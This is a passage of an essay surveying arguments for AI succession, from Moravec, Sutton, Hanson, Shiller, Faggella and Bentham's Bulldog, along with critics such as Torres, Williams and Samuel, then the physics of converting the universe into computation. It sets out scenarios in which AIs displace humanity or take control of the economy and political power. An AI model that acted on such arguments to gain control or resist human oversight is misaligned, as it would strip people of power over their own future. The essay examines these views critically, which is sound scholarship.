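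Moravec's version of the argument is more practical. He says that since change is inevitable, embracing it improves our day-to-day odds of survival and prepares us to meet competitors. This is good advice if the change will come at the same time whatever we do. But embracing it may bring it sooner, as Moravec's promise of discovering "interesting surprises sooner" suggests, and people would then have less time to prepare.

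Sutton has other reasons for optimism. He considers the arrival of designed minds one of the universe's great stages, along with the formation of stars and the beginning of life, and says we should be proud of causing it. But a great change can be terrible for those it happens to, and the universe has no preferences for it to satisfy. Sutton also thinks the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s could have thought the same about the tsar and still wanted to know what kind of revolution was being proposed.

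Sutton differs from Hanson on whether AIs are our offspring. He says we can choose to celebrate them as our children or recoil from them as strangers, and he finds it odd that so strong a feeling could be a choice. If it is a choice, kinship can't also be a fact that obliges us to hand over power. Patel pointed out that kinship wouldn't be enough to justify this anyway, since the Nazis were human and nobody would be content to leave the world to a future generation of them. Kinship also doesn't reduce the harm when a child kills its parents.

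Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat children. They don't plan a child's whole career, but they try to raise someone who is honest and refuses to do harm. Sutton first asked whether there are any universal values to teach, then accepted the idea of teaching general principles and added one of his own, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". This condition is attractive but fits badly with the rest of his view. Many people would refuse to give up power to AI if asked. If succession will happen anyway, it will be imposed on them, but if it must be voluntary, they might prevent it by refusing.

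Sutton hasn't become more cautious since. In the same month as the interview, he told a conference in Shanghai that people and organisations who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the city government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In a 2026 talk, he called AI the "inevitable next big step" in the universe's development and recommended courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

### Who would accept the indifferent heir

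An AI that knew everything we have written and wanted only computing power would satisfy Moravec's argument in *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent robots to be able to continue our culture "however inhuman" they were in detail, and this AI could maintain and improve itself while carrying an enormous amount of that culture. It would not fit his later plan for human retirement, because retired humans would need machines that wanted to support them.

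Minsky would have more trouble with it. He might accept a machine as a child if it used its computing power to extend science, since he valued sciences for their own sake. But he was wary of minds that get locked into forms that "resist all further growth", and a machine that accumulated processors without using them for anything would be a clear case of the waste he feared.

The machine is clearly a descendant by Hanson's definition. It values neither love nor liberty, so it falls short of the hopeful picture in his 2023 article, but his later standard is based on inherited features and the ability to spread, and the machine has plenty of both. Daniel Faggella even titled his interview with Hanson *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. Hanson could still reject the machine if it harmed our other descendants. If it left them alone and filled the rest of the galaxy with processors, his argument gives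 little reason to object.

Sutton's four premises imply that a machine would gain power if it were more intelligent than anything else, whatever its goals. He could call that a bad outcome, especially if nobody had agreed to it. He would find it harder to blame the machine for not sharing our goals, since he thinks it arrogant to assume that ours are best.

The machine might also have learned less from us than it has in this example. Sutton expects future AIs to learn mainly from their own experience, and he reminded Patel that the game-playing program AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by doing without human knowledge. If he is right, the AIs most likely to succeed us will inherit less of our culture than today's chatbots do, and Hanson's third step will become harder to defend as AIs improve.

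## Replacing humanity with a better successor

Some advocates of AI succession think people are selfish if they refuse to make way for AIs that would have better lives than ours or be worth more than we are. These advocates don't care much whether the AIs are our descendants.

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), makes the most careful case for this view:

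1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If we can make future lives much better without giving up much ourselves, we should, even if this changes who those future people are.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and they would support better lives if we used them for artificial creatures.
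5. Humanity could die out gradually without great cost to the people then alive.
6. So once such creatures are possible, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People would have artificial successors in place of children, or each generation would be much smaller than the last. He claims that this would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to go along with it.

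### Whether we owe the future the best possible lives

Shiller assumes the first two premises and argues for the third using the example of climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain. But climate policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or two, nearly everyone alive under a bad policy would never have existed without it, so it would not have made them worse off. If the policy is still wrong, we must have some reason to prefer a future with better lives, even when different people live them.

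Shiller thinks the same reason applies to making the future much better. Suppose one policy leads to people with a well-being of 5, and another to different people with a well-being of 9. Choosing the first doesn't lower anyone from 9 to 5, so it is hard to say whether that choice harms the future or only fails to benefit it. His argument doesn't need the total view, because someone who just wants whoever exists to be as well off as possible could agree with it.

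A critic could accept the judgement about climate and still reject replacement. Perhaps we owe future generations decent lives, but not the best lives anyone could design. People in a hot, hungry future would not have decent lives, while people in an ordinary human future might. Shiller calls the view that we owe future generations little extreme, but this critic thinks we owe them a good deal.

Shiller also considers whether hardship gives human life its depth. He replies that designers could include as much hardship as was good for their creations, and that humans would be remarkably lucky to have the right amount already. People do not teach children to waste money so that they will value solvency more later.

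Transhumanists who favour enhancement will ask why we shouldn't improve human beings instead. Shiller expects building good lives from scratch to be easier than repairing bodies and minds that did not evolve to be easy to fix. Even perfected humans would need food and space that more efficient creatures could do without. AI has also advanced faster than enhancement. But progress in making AI more capable doesn't show that developers could make a happy mind, whereas we already know that humans can be happy.

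The last objection Shiller considers is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than we do. He adds that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities if diversity required it, which strictly speaking would not be extinction.

In a footnote, Shiller says it is about as plausible that we should replace all animal life too, because wild animals suffer so much. Many readers will take this as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. He allows sceptics to treat the paper as a case against its own assumptions, provided they say which one they reject.

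### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI market-research firm, has popularised the phrase "worthy successor". He means a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future in our place. He looks for two traits:

- **Consciousness.** The successor must have experiences, ideally richer ones than ours.
- **Autopoiesis.** Biologists use this word for a living thing's ability to maintain and remake itself. Faggella uses it for a mind's capacity to keep developing new powers.

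A machine that accumulated processors but felt nothing would fail his first test. A population of artificial creatures that stayed healthy and contented forever without developing further would fail the second, though it might be just what Shiller wants.

Faggella's standard is hard to apply. At a symposium in New York in September 2025, he suggested that AI might create forms of moral value that people could never dream of. If so, people could not recognise that value themselves. They would have to rely on the AI's own claim to have created it, and an unworthy successor could make the same claim. Faggella has called for international coordination on AI, which makes sense if people will get only one chance to choose.

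The Trajectory, his interview series about worthy successors, includes people who don't want AI to replace us. In *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Joe Carlsmith hopes AI will help humanity become wiser. Nick Bostrom's episode is titled "AGI That Saves Room for Us". The astronomer Martin Rees is more willing to accept replacement in *If They’re Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, but judging by the title, only if the AIs are conscious.

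### The public dispute over AI succession

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted a war over this question. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls a godlike machine an artilect, short for "artificial intellect". Cosmists want to build artilects and think it would be a tragedy for the universe if nobody did. Terrans think the risk to humanity is too great and are prepared to fight to stop them. A third party, the Cyborgists, hope to become artilects themselves. De Garis expected the Terrans to strike before the machines became too powerful, starting a war late this century that could kill billions. He still sympathised mostly with the Cosmists.

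So far people have only argued, and they have not always taken the sides de Garis expected. Many of those building powerful AI, including Elon Musk, say they fear it.

Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 for objecting to the idea that digital minds should take over. The term compares favouring one's own species to racism. The public accounts come from Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue, not from Page. The accusation is partly fair if digital minds can suffer and Musk would ignore their suffering because they run on silicon. But someone can object to losing control of the world without thinking that whoever takes it is inferior.

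In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this looked increasingly probable. In October 2026 he presented the same role as an achievement. Mother Jones quotes his post that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and interprets it as support for an AI that "tramples us all". Musk didn't write that, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) notes that he still talks about the risks of AI. He may imagine people travelling with the machines, or merging with them through Neuralink. But a bootloader is no longer needed once the system has started, and he did not say what would happen to humans after that.

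The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the New York symposium and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella, who organised the event, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether AI might carry it further. Afterwards, a biologist told Samuel that he wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then control its own evolution. He expected only a select group of humans to make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company didn't mind if no humans did, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense survive.

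Samuel says that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, and concludes that successionism is becoming highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since the former congressman Brad Carson came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Some leaders of AI companies also publicly reject succession. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, saying that we "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

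*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests why the idea that AI should succeed humanity might spread among people who build AI. Working on something that could end humanity may be less painful for them if they can see that ending as good, heroic or inevitable. This could explain why someone believes in succession, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. People who fear being replaced also have a motive for their beliefs.

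### Torres on two ways to end the species

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, thinks that transhumanists and successionists disagree less than they seem to. Torres distinguishes AIs that would displace us from posthumans we would become through enhancement, merging or uploading. In Torres's view, either outcome would mean the extinction of our species, and the two camps mostly disagree about what should come next.

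In *Human Extinction* (2023), Torres distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species disappears for good, from final extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who fears only final extinction may sound like a defender of humanity yet be content for human beings to disappear. A technologist who promises to save "intelligent life" may hold this view.

But terminal extinction without final extinction could happen in very different ways. If everyone uploaded by choice and survived the procedure, our species would end without anyone dying. An AI could also kill everyone and then fill the galaxy with happy minds. *Why I am not a successionist* compares human evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over. The essay favours a future with our actual descendants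 over one with AI successors, even if the AIs would produce more value in total.

Torres applies the label "pro-extinctionist" widely in Silicon Valley. It fits Shiller, who uses the word "extinction" himself, better than it fits Sam Altman. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* does claim that even Altman's best outcome would eliminate humanity. It argues that he wants people and AI to be one team, and that people would have to become digital because AI can't become biological.

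Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to preserve brains for uploading. But he called uploading the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge, and his 2017 post also allowed for looser kinds, such as friendship with a chatbot, that wouldn't turn anyone into software. Truthdig objects that friendship isn't a true merge. That may be a fair criticism of how Altman uses the word, but it doesn't show that he wants everyone to upload. He has said much less about what would happen to people who decline.

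The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* argues that uploads would be a new species because they would have no bodies and could share memories. It also predicts that the rich would never let the rest of us join them. If so, billions of ordinary humans would remain, and merging alone would not make humanity extinct. Torres's conclusion also requires the claim that unaltered humans could not survive for long beside posthumans.

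### Whether unaltered humans could survive beside posthumans

Posthumans might kill us for our resources, but they would not gain much by it. Nearly all the sun's energy misses Earth, as Bernal noted, so a civilisation that could collect it would lose almost nothing by leaving us the sunlight that reaches Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky has replied that a billionaire with $170 billion won't give you $77 just because it is a similarly tiny part of his fortune. He is right that sparing us so little sunlight isn't enough of a reason to expect it if the posthumans don't care about us at all, but it might be if they cared even slightly.

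Unaltered humans could also lose out through ordinary competition. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a hypothetical company whose AI can do almost everything better than people can, so that human managers only slow it down. If every company went this way, people could lose control of the economy without any AI rebelling. They might then be unable to afford land or energy because machines would pay more for them.

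The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, thinks AI would have no need to get rid of us, because we are so useful. Our usefulness might protect us for a while, but probably not once robots can do the same work more cheaply. Stock also accepts that within 200 years we might seem like ants to a superintelligence, which could destroy us without meaning to.

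Horses show what can happen to a species when its labour loses its value. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million horses by 1960. They survived largely because people liked them. The Amish are a more encouraging example. They refuse much modern technology but live beside one of the most powerful societies in history. About 400,000 Amish now live in North America, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. They depend on their neighbours' tolerance and on laws that protect their property.

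Coexistence is therefore possible, but unaltered humans could not enforce it themselves. It would depend on what posthumans wanted and whether they kept any promises. Torres has good reason to distrust plans that don't explain how coexistence would work, but the lack of an explanation doesn't show that it couldn't.

Humanity might also disappear because nearly everyone chose to change. Torres would still call this extinction, but it would be hard to say whom it harmed if the change preserved each person and those who refused were free to live as before.

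### Replacing ourselves with nobody

If AIs can't be conscious, replacing humanity with them would leave a world in which nothing went well or badly for anyone. Shiller calls doubts about artificial consciousness "very reasonable", especially the doubt that we could ever know whether an AI is conscious. But he points out that they don't settle the moral question, since someone who rejects replacement only for this reason would have to accept it if scientists discovered that AIs were conscious.

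Some uncertainty about whether AIs would be conscious might not defeat his argument. Suppose artificial lives would be five times as good as the human lives we could support with the same resources. Someone who only wanted to maximise expected well-being would favour replacement if the chance that AIs were conscious was above 20 per cent. But that could mean accepting an almost 80 per cent chance that no conscious beings would remain. This is a terrible risk, and it would be reasonable to refuse it even if replacement had higher expected well-being.

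Even if Shiller's argument is sound, it would be reasonable to wait. If the successors' utopia could last a million years, delaying it by a century to find out whether they were conscious would shorten it by about 0.01 per cent, while replacing ourselves too early could lose everything.

Waiting would help only if the question has an answer that people can find. Shiller suggests judging artificial minds as we judge animals, by whether they behave like us as a result of similar processes. But chatbots' behaviour is poor evidence, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Susan Schneider says in an interview for The Trajectory that a fluent chatbot can use the concept of consciousness without being conscious. Researchers would need to know which internal processes matter, and they don't yet agree on this even for humans.

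### The cost to the people asked to leave

Shiller's principle applies only if we would sacrifice fairly little. He says the last humans needn't feel despair or loneliness, since they would have one another and their artificial successors for company. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to doubt this in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He imagines that everyone becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects that many activities, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless, and that people would lose much of their interest in life. Shiller could reply that artificial successors would continue our research and read our books, though this might comfort researchers and writers more than people who had hoped for grandchildren.

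Voluntary extinction would also be very hard to achieve, because a small minority determined to have children could repopulate the world. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and 8 billion people would shrink to fewer than 8,000 in about 600 years. But if 1 per cent of people refused, and they and their descendants had three children per couple, that group of 80 million would grow to 8 billion in less than 350 years.

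Shiller's proposal could therefore shrink humanity by consent, but probably not end it. He accepts that reproductive freedom may give people the final moral say over what kind of children to have. Other successionists are less careful about consent. The biologist at the New York symposium, for example, expected many people to be left behind and did not tell Samuel how they would agree to it.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten asks how we would react to someone who wanted to replace all Chinese people with robots. Hardly anyone would want to associate with that person, and the commenter asks why wanting to replace everybody should be more acceptable. A successionist can correctly answer that replacing everyone doesn't single out a group for contempt. But the first proposal is also wrong because it treats living people as if others could decide whether their community should continue.

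### Williams's defence of human partiality

Shiller compares attachment to our own species with biases in favour of our own race or sex. The English philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He agreed that human beings have no special importance to the universe, but only because nothing is important to the universe. He argued that we are important to ourselves, and that "she is a human being" is already a reason to rescue a stranger. Racists usually add claims about intelligence or honesty to "he is white", which suggests that even they don't think race is enough of a reason.

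Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who understand us well and conclude that the world would be better without us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning convincing and want to help them. He thinks the right question to ask those humans is which side they are on. Samuel makes a similar objection to successionism, arguing that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

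Williams's argument is a good answer to the charge that people who resist replacement must secretly believe humans are superior. A mother who saves her own child from a fire first needn't think he is better than the neighbours' child. But her love doesn't entitle her to evict the neighbours to give him more space. Similarly, Williams's argument gives us a reason to refuse to be replaced, but it doesn't justify mistreating conscious AIs.

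Williams's aliens would also remove people who already exist, whereas Shiller's plan would let everyone alive keep their lives and end the species later. Loyalty to human beings more obviously forbids removing existing people than ending the species in this way. A defender of Williams can reply that people also care about the future of things they belong to, such as families and languages, and that humanity is one of them.

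It is harder to know what loyalty requires when posthumans develop from us. A woman whose daughter has replaced half her brain with artificial parts will probably still side with her. After a thousand years of further changes, the woman's descendants might have less in common with her than with an AI.

In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) take a position between Shiller's and Williams's. They hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and we should preserve it. They would consider a successor only if something such as an incurable virus pushed us to the brink of extinction, and the successor's task would then be to preserve and pass on our value. Even someone who strongly opposes replacement could want such a backup.

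### Who should decide the future

Hyperdimensional also objects to a future in which kind machines run the world and treat humans well. The newsletter's author, "an unapologetic human chauvinist", wants people to remain in charge of world affairs, whether or not they are the most intelligent. Humans built civilisation, and a citizen doesn't lose the right to direct their own life because a neighbour has better judgement.

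The point about citizens is a strong argument for letting people direct their own lives, but a weaker one for letting them rule everyone else. Having built civilisation might not entitle us to govern conscious AIs that never agreed to it and would presumably want to direct their own lives too.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that AIs should eventually make most of the important decisions. The essay is a personal guest post on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation where the blogger was a visiting scholar, and it isn't Forethought's own proposal. It differs from Shiller's because humans would survive. People would first look for strong evidence that the AIs:

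- had no hidden aims of their own;
- were better than the best humans at moral philosophy;
- would change their values in response to good reasons, but not erratically;
- had already made good decisions when less was at stake.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks humans will probably waste most of the good that the future could contain, because they rarely think hard about morality and often ignore their own conclusions. One way to hand power to AIs would be to give them political rights, since there might eventually be enough of them to outvote us. If the alternative is to deny rights to vast numbers of conscious beings, this looks more like an extension of democracy than a coup.

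The blogger compares handing power to AIs with electing representatives. But voters can remove a representative who disappoints them, which they could not easily do with a superintelligence. Handing power to future generations is a closer comparison, but those generations will be human, and nobody has had to decide whether to let them exist.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry that we would dislike the AIs' decisions by proposing that human values govern the solar system and perhaps some nearby space, while the AIs use distant space to produce as much value as possible. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth, and someone who wants to maximise value would give up very little. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so leaving one to humans would reduce what the galaxy could support by less than one part in 100 billion.

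The deal also weakens Shiller's argument. In his scenario, the successors need our resources because they share a planet with us. If they could settle elsewhere, human extinction would hardly improve the future, and his own principle would no longer require it. He could still object that, until they reached other stars, the successors would do more good with Earth's resources than we would, but humanity would be permanently lost for a temporary gain.

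Some people would still dislike the bargain. Bentham's Bulldog admits that these people might be horrified if the AIs decided to fill distant space with enormous numbers of lives barely worth living. Humans would also have no way to enforce the deal against beings that controlled nearly everything else. The blogger wants AIs whose values can change, but this promise would have to last for millions of years. Making it permanent would lock in at least one present-day value, while AIs that could reconsider it might one day conclude that the solar system was too valuable to leave to humans.

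## Turning the matter of the universe into minds

Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving AIs distant space to use as they think best. They would then have to decide what to do with the matter in it. Some transhumanists think as much of it as possible should become part of a mind. They want to rebuild planets, and eventually other galaxies, into computers so that intelligence can grow without limit. Bernal's colonists would also have left for other stars, but mostly to find more sunlight and raw material.

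### Four arguments for limitless growth

Max More made "Boundless Expansion" the first principle of extropianism, his version of transhumanism. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) defines extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. More wants people to have more of all these, to live without a fixed limit and to keep expanding into the universe, mainly because he thinks limits prevent people from realising themselves. He also sees expansion as the next stage of a process in which mindless matter slowly developed brains, and he expects space to provide far more energy and resources than Earth can.

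Hans Moravec's argument relies more on competition. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) predicts that robots will settle space because people are badly suited to it. As unclaimed territory runs out, the robots that make better use of their matter will succeed, until all activity is part of a computation. He supposes that 100 atoms could store one bit and that a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings would take 10<sup>18</sup> bits. The solar system could then hold 10<sup>30</sup> cities of a million people each. For the visible universe he gives 10<sup>51</sup> cities, although his figures multiply to 10<sup>52</sup>.

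The idea appeals to Moravec because hardly any matter does "interesting work" now, and turning it into minds would use it more efficiently. But he doesn't expect humans to do well. Uploaded people would have to pay for their simulated bodies, and he compares them to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, they would replace their minds part by part with software bought from AIs, until they were no longer human.

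The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has a happier ending in mind. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides the history of the universe into six epochs:

1. physics and chemistry
2. life and DNA
3. brains
4. technology
5. the merger of human intelligence with technology
6. the universe "wakes up"

In Kurzweil's sixth epoch, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computronium, which *The Singularity is Nearer* describes as matter with "the ultimate density of computation". In the interview *The technology of universal intelligence*, Kurzweil (2003) said that filling our part of the universe with intelligence could be called an end in itself. He also expects intelligence to become powerful enough to choose what happens to the universe, instead of leaving it to gravity and other mindless forces.

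Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases a similar goal on thermodynamics. Its best-known advocate, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, launched it on Twitter in May 2022 under the name Beff Jezos, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the argument:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures free energy, which can do useful work, and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
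2. Living things are good at this, and intelligence helps them find more energy.
3. The universe therefore favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
4. We should follow this "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

Jezos and bayeslord say e/acc has no particular allegiance to biology, and that intelligence will need other materials if it is to reach the stars. E/acc also welcomes a process that produces more entropy, whereas the Ottawa Citizen (1995) described More's followers, the extropians, as devoted to fighting it.

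### How much a kilogram could compute

In the talk *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil (2002) distinguished two ways for intelligence to grow. It can grow inwards, by computing with finer pieces of matter, or outwards, by using more matter, and physics limits both.

The inward limit comes from energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, starts from a result in quantum mechanics: a system needs a minimum time to change from one distinguishable state to another, and that time is shorter if it has more energy. This gives

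maximum operations per second = 2*E* / π*ħ*

where *E* is the computer's energy and *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds. A kilogram of matter contains 9.0 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules by Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, so it can perform at most about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't help, because each one then gets less energy and runs more slowly.

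Nobody knows how to build anything close to this. Nearly all the energy in an ordinary computer is locked up in the mass of its particles, and Lloyd warns that engineers may never reach the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes the true limit at least a thousand times lower. It also considers a more realistic computer that stores its information in atomic nuclei and could perform about 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. One kilogram could still run 10<sup>22</sup> emulated brains if each needed 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the low end of what most experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected.

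Exponential growth would bring computers to even Lloyd's limit fairly soon. If a one-kilogram laptop performs 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second today, and the speed of laptops of that mass doubles every two years, they will reach the limit in about 250 years. After that, more computing would require more matter.

### How much thinking the Sun could power

Computers also have to get rid of heat. Lloyd credits the physicist Rolf Landauer with showing that erasing one bit of information must give off at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. The information has to go somewhere, and if it leaves the computer's memory it ends up in the random motion of molecules. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature:

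- energy per erasure = 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules
- the Sun's output = 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> joules a second
- erasures per second = 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup>

If an emulated brain performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and each operation erases 100 bits, the Sun could power about 10<sup>27</sup> such brains, or more than 10<sup>17</sup> for every person alive now. This assumes that machines capture all the sunlight and waste none of it.

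A colder computer could do more with the same energy. At 30 kelvin each erasure takes a tenth of the energy it does at 300 kelvin, so the Sun could power ten times as many. But cold objects radiate heat very slowly. A shell that gave off the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin would need a radius about 1.7 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. At 30 kelvin the radius would have to be a hundred times larger, well beyond Neptune.

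Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, not to computing in general, so 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> is a firm limit only on erasures. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation using only steps that can be run backwards, which in principle need not give off heat. Real machines make mistakes, however, and have to erase information to correct them.

### Sending probes to other galaxies

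Growing outwards means sending machines that can build more machines when they arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), argue that a civilisation able to travel between stars could start settling every galaxy within reach fairly easily. Their plan has four main stages:

1. Robots mine Mercury and build solar collectors from it. The collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up.
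2. The collectors form a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of satellites around the Sun that captures much of its light.
3. The swarm powers fixed launchers that fire small probes at other galaxies. Launchers are more efficient than rockets, which have to carry their own fuel.
4. Each probe slows down when it arrives, finds raw material, and builds copies of itself and whatever else its makers want.

According to the blog Interweave Consulting (2015), Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days. In *The far future of intelligent life across the universe*, a talk on the same plan, Armstrong estimates that half of Mercury's mass would make a shell about half a millimetre thick at the planet's present distance from the Sun. That is plenty of material, because the swarm would consist mostly of mirrors.

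The six hours in the title is how long the Sun would take to produce the energy needed for the launches. At today's rate, humanity would take about 14 billion years to use that much. Only someone who already has the swarm could easily supply it, and no one has yet built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock.

The number of reachable galaxies depends greatly on travel speed. The forum post *What are the claims/arguments made in "Eternity in Six Hours"?* gives the paper's figures as 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.13 billion at 99 per cent. Nearly doubling the speed multiplies the number by more than 35.

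Armstrong and Sandberg mainly wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common. If spreading between galaxies is easy, aliens from millions of other galaxies have had time to reach ours. Kurzweil concludes that we are probably the first. Alternatively, the journey may be much harder than calculations suggest. The astronomer David Kipping tries to rely less on guesses about technology in a model described in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). Its only inputs are how often galaxies produce probes, how fast the probes travel and when they first appear.

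### Why most galaxies are out of reach

The expansion of the universe is speeding up. In the long run, distances between widely separated galaxies will double roughly every 12 billion years. If they doubled at this steady rate from now on, a beam of light leaving Earth today would cross about 8.6 billion light years in the first 12 billion years, measured on a map of where galaxies are now. In the next 12 billion years it would cross only half as much of the map, because galaxies would be twice as far apart, and the distance would halve again with each later doubling. The total would never exceed about 17 billion light years, however long the beam travelled.

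A fuller calculation gives about 16.5 billion light years. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region within this distance the affectable universe. It makes up less than 5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe, which extends about 46 billion light years in every direction. We can see galaxies beyond the affectable universe only because their light left them billions of years ago.

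This rules out Kurzweil's sixth epoch if he means the whole universe. In 2002 he estimated that intelligence could fill it within 300 years, assuming that computing power would keep growing a thousandfold every decade. But in 300 years light travels only about 0.3 per cent of the way across our galaxy. He acknowledged that his estimate needed a way around the speed of light, perhaps wormholes, and called this a conjecture.

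Even the reachable part couldn't support his rate of growth. A civilisation filling a sphere 1,000 light years in radius and expanding at the speed of light would take 260 years to double its volume. At a radius of a million light years, doubling would take 260,000 years.

Even if the settled galaxies formed a single mind, it would eventually split into many. Gravity holds nearby galaxies together, but the expansion of the universe will carry each group away from the others until no message can cross the gap. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), by the physicist S. Jay Olson, concerns this problem.

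*Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) bases its timeline of the far future on today's standard theory of the universe's expansion and warns that a new theory could alter that timeline dramatically.

### Whether thought could go on for ever

A finite amount of matter and energy might support endless thought if each thought used less energy than the one before. Freeman Dyson proposed this in a 1979 paper, *Time Without End*. Living things would become colder and slower as the universe cooled, and would hibernate for longer and longer periods to shed their heat.

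Suppose a society uses one unit of energy in its first era of thought. In each later era it does the same amount of thinking at half the previous temperature, which takes half the energy. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which never exceeds 2. The society could therefore have infinitely many eras on two units of energy, although each would take longer than the last. Dyson estimated that a civilisation as complex as ours could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours.

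He was writing before astronomers discovered that the universe's expansion is accelerating. Two decades later, the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman answered him in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. An accelerating universe never cools to absolute zero, because its horizon gives off faint radiation at a few times 10<sup>−30</sup> kelvin. Once the society reaches that temperature, the energy it needs for thought stops falling. If an era of thought takes one unit of energy at 300 kelvin, it takes about 10<sup>−32</sup> units at the lowest temperature, so two units would sustain at most a few times 10<sup>32</sup> eras rather than infinitely many.

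Even a mind that used reversible computing to save energy would eventually need more matter to keep having new thoughts. With a limited memory, it could be in only a limited number of states, so if it ran forever it would have to start repeating itself. Adding memory requires matter, and the supply within reach is finite.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that eternal life for material beings is implausible in any universe. Dyson later argued that minds working by continuous changes rather than digital steps might be an exception if the universe's expansion weren't accelerating, but current evidence suggests that it is. Krauss and Starkman themselves raise the possibility that life or information could pass into a new "baby" universe, though no one knows whether it can. So on present physics, intelligence could grow for a very long time but not without end, and More's "boundless" is true only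 in the sense that nobody has to fix the boundary in advance.

### Intelligence without feeling or good aims

Limits don't make expansion a bad idea, since a project can be worthwhile without lasting forever. But its advocates still have to explain what makes all this intelligence good.

A galaxy-sized machine that felt nothing would contain no lives that go well, even if it calculated endless digits of pi. Someone could answer that knowledge has value even when nobody enjoys it, and the philosopher Nick Land, an earlier accelerationist, apparently holds a similar view. Science and Culture, a site hostile to his ideas, quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê as saying that Land is committed to an "inhuman" knowing of reality rather than to improving humanity. This position is consistent, but it gives most people no reason to share his goal.

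Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will outcompete them. They suggest that consciousness appears once a mind passes a certain level of scale and complexity. They offer no evidence for this, and Moravec's account of competition gives a reason to doubt it. If the market eliminates simulated bodies because they take too many resources to run, it might eliminate feelings for the same reason, unless feelings help a mind do its work.

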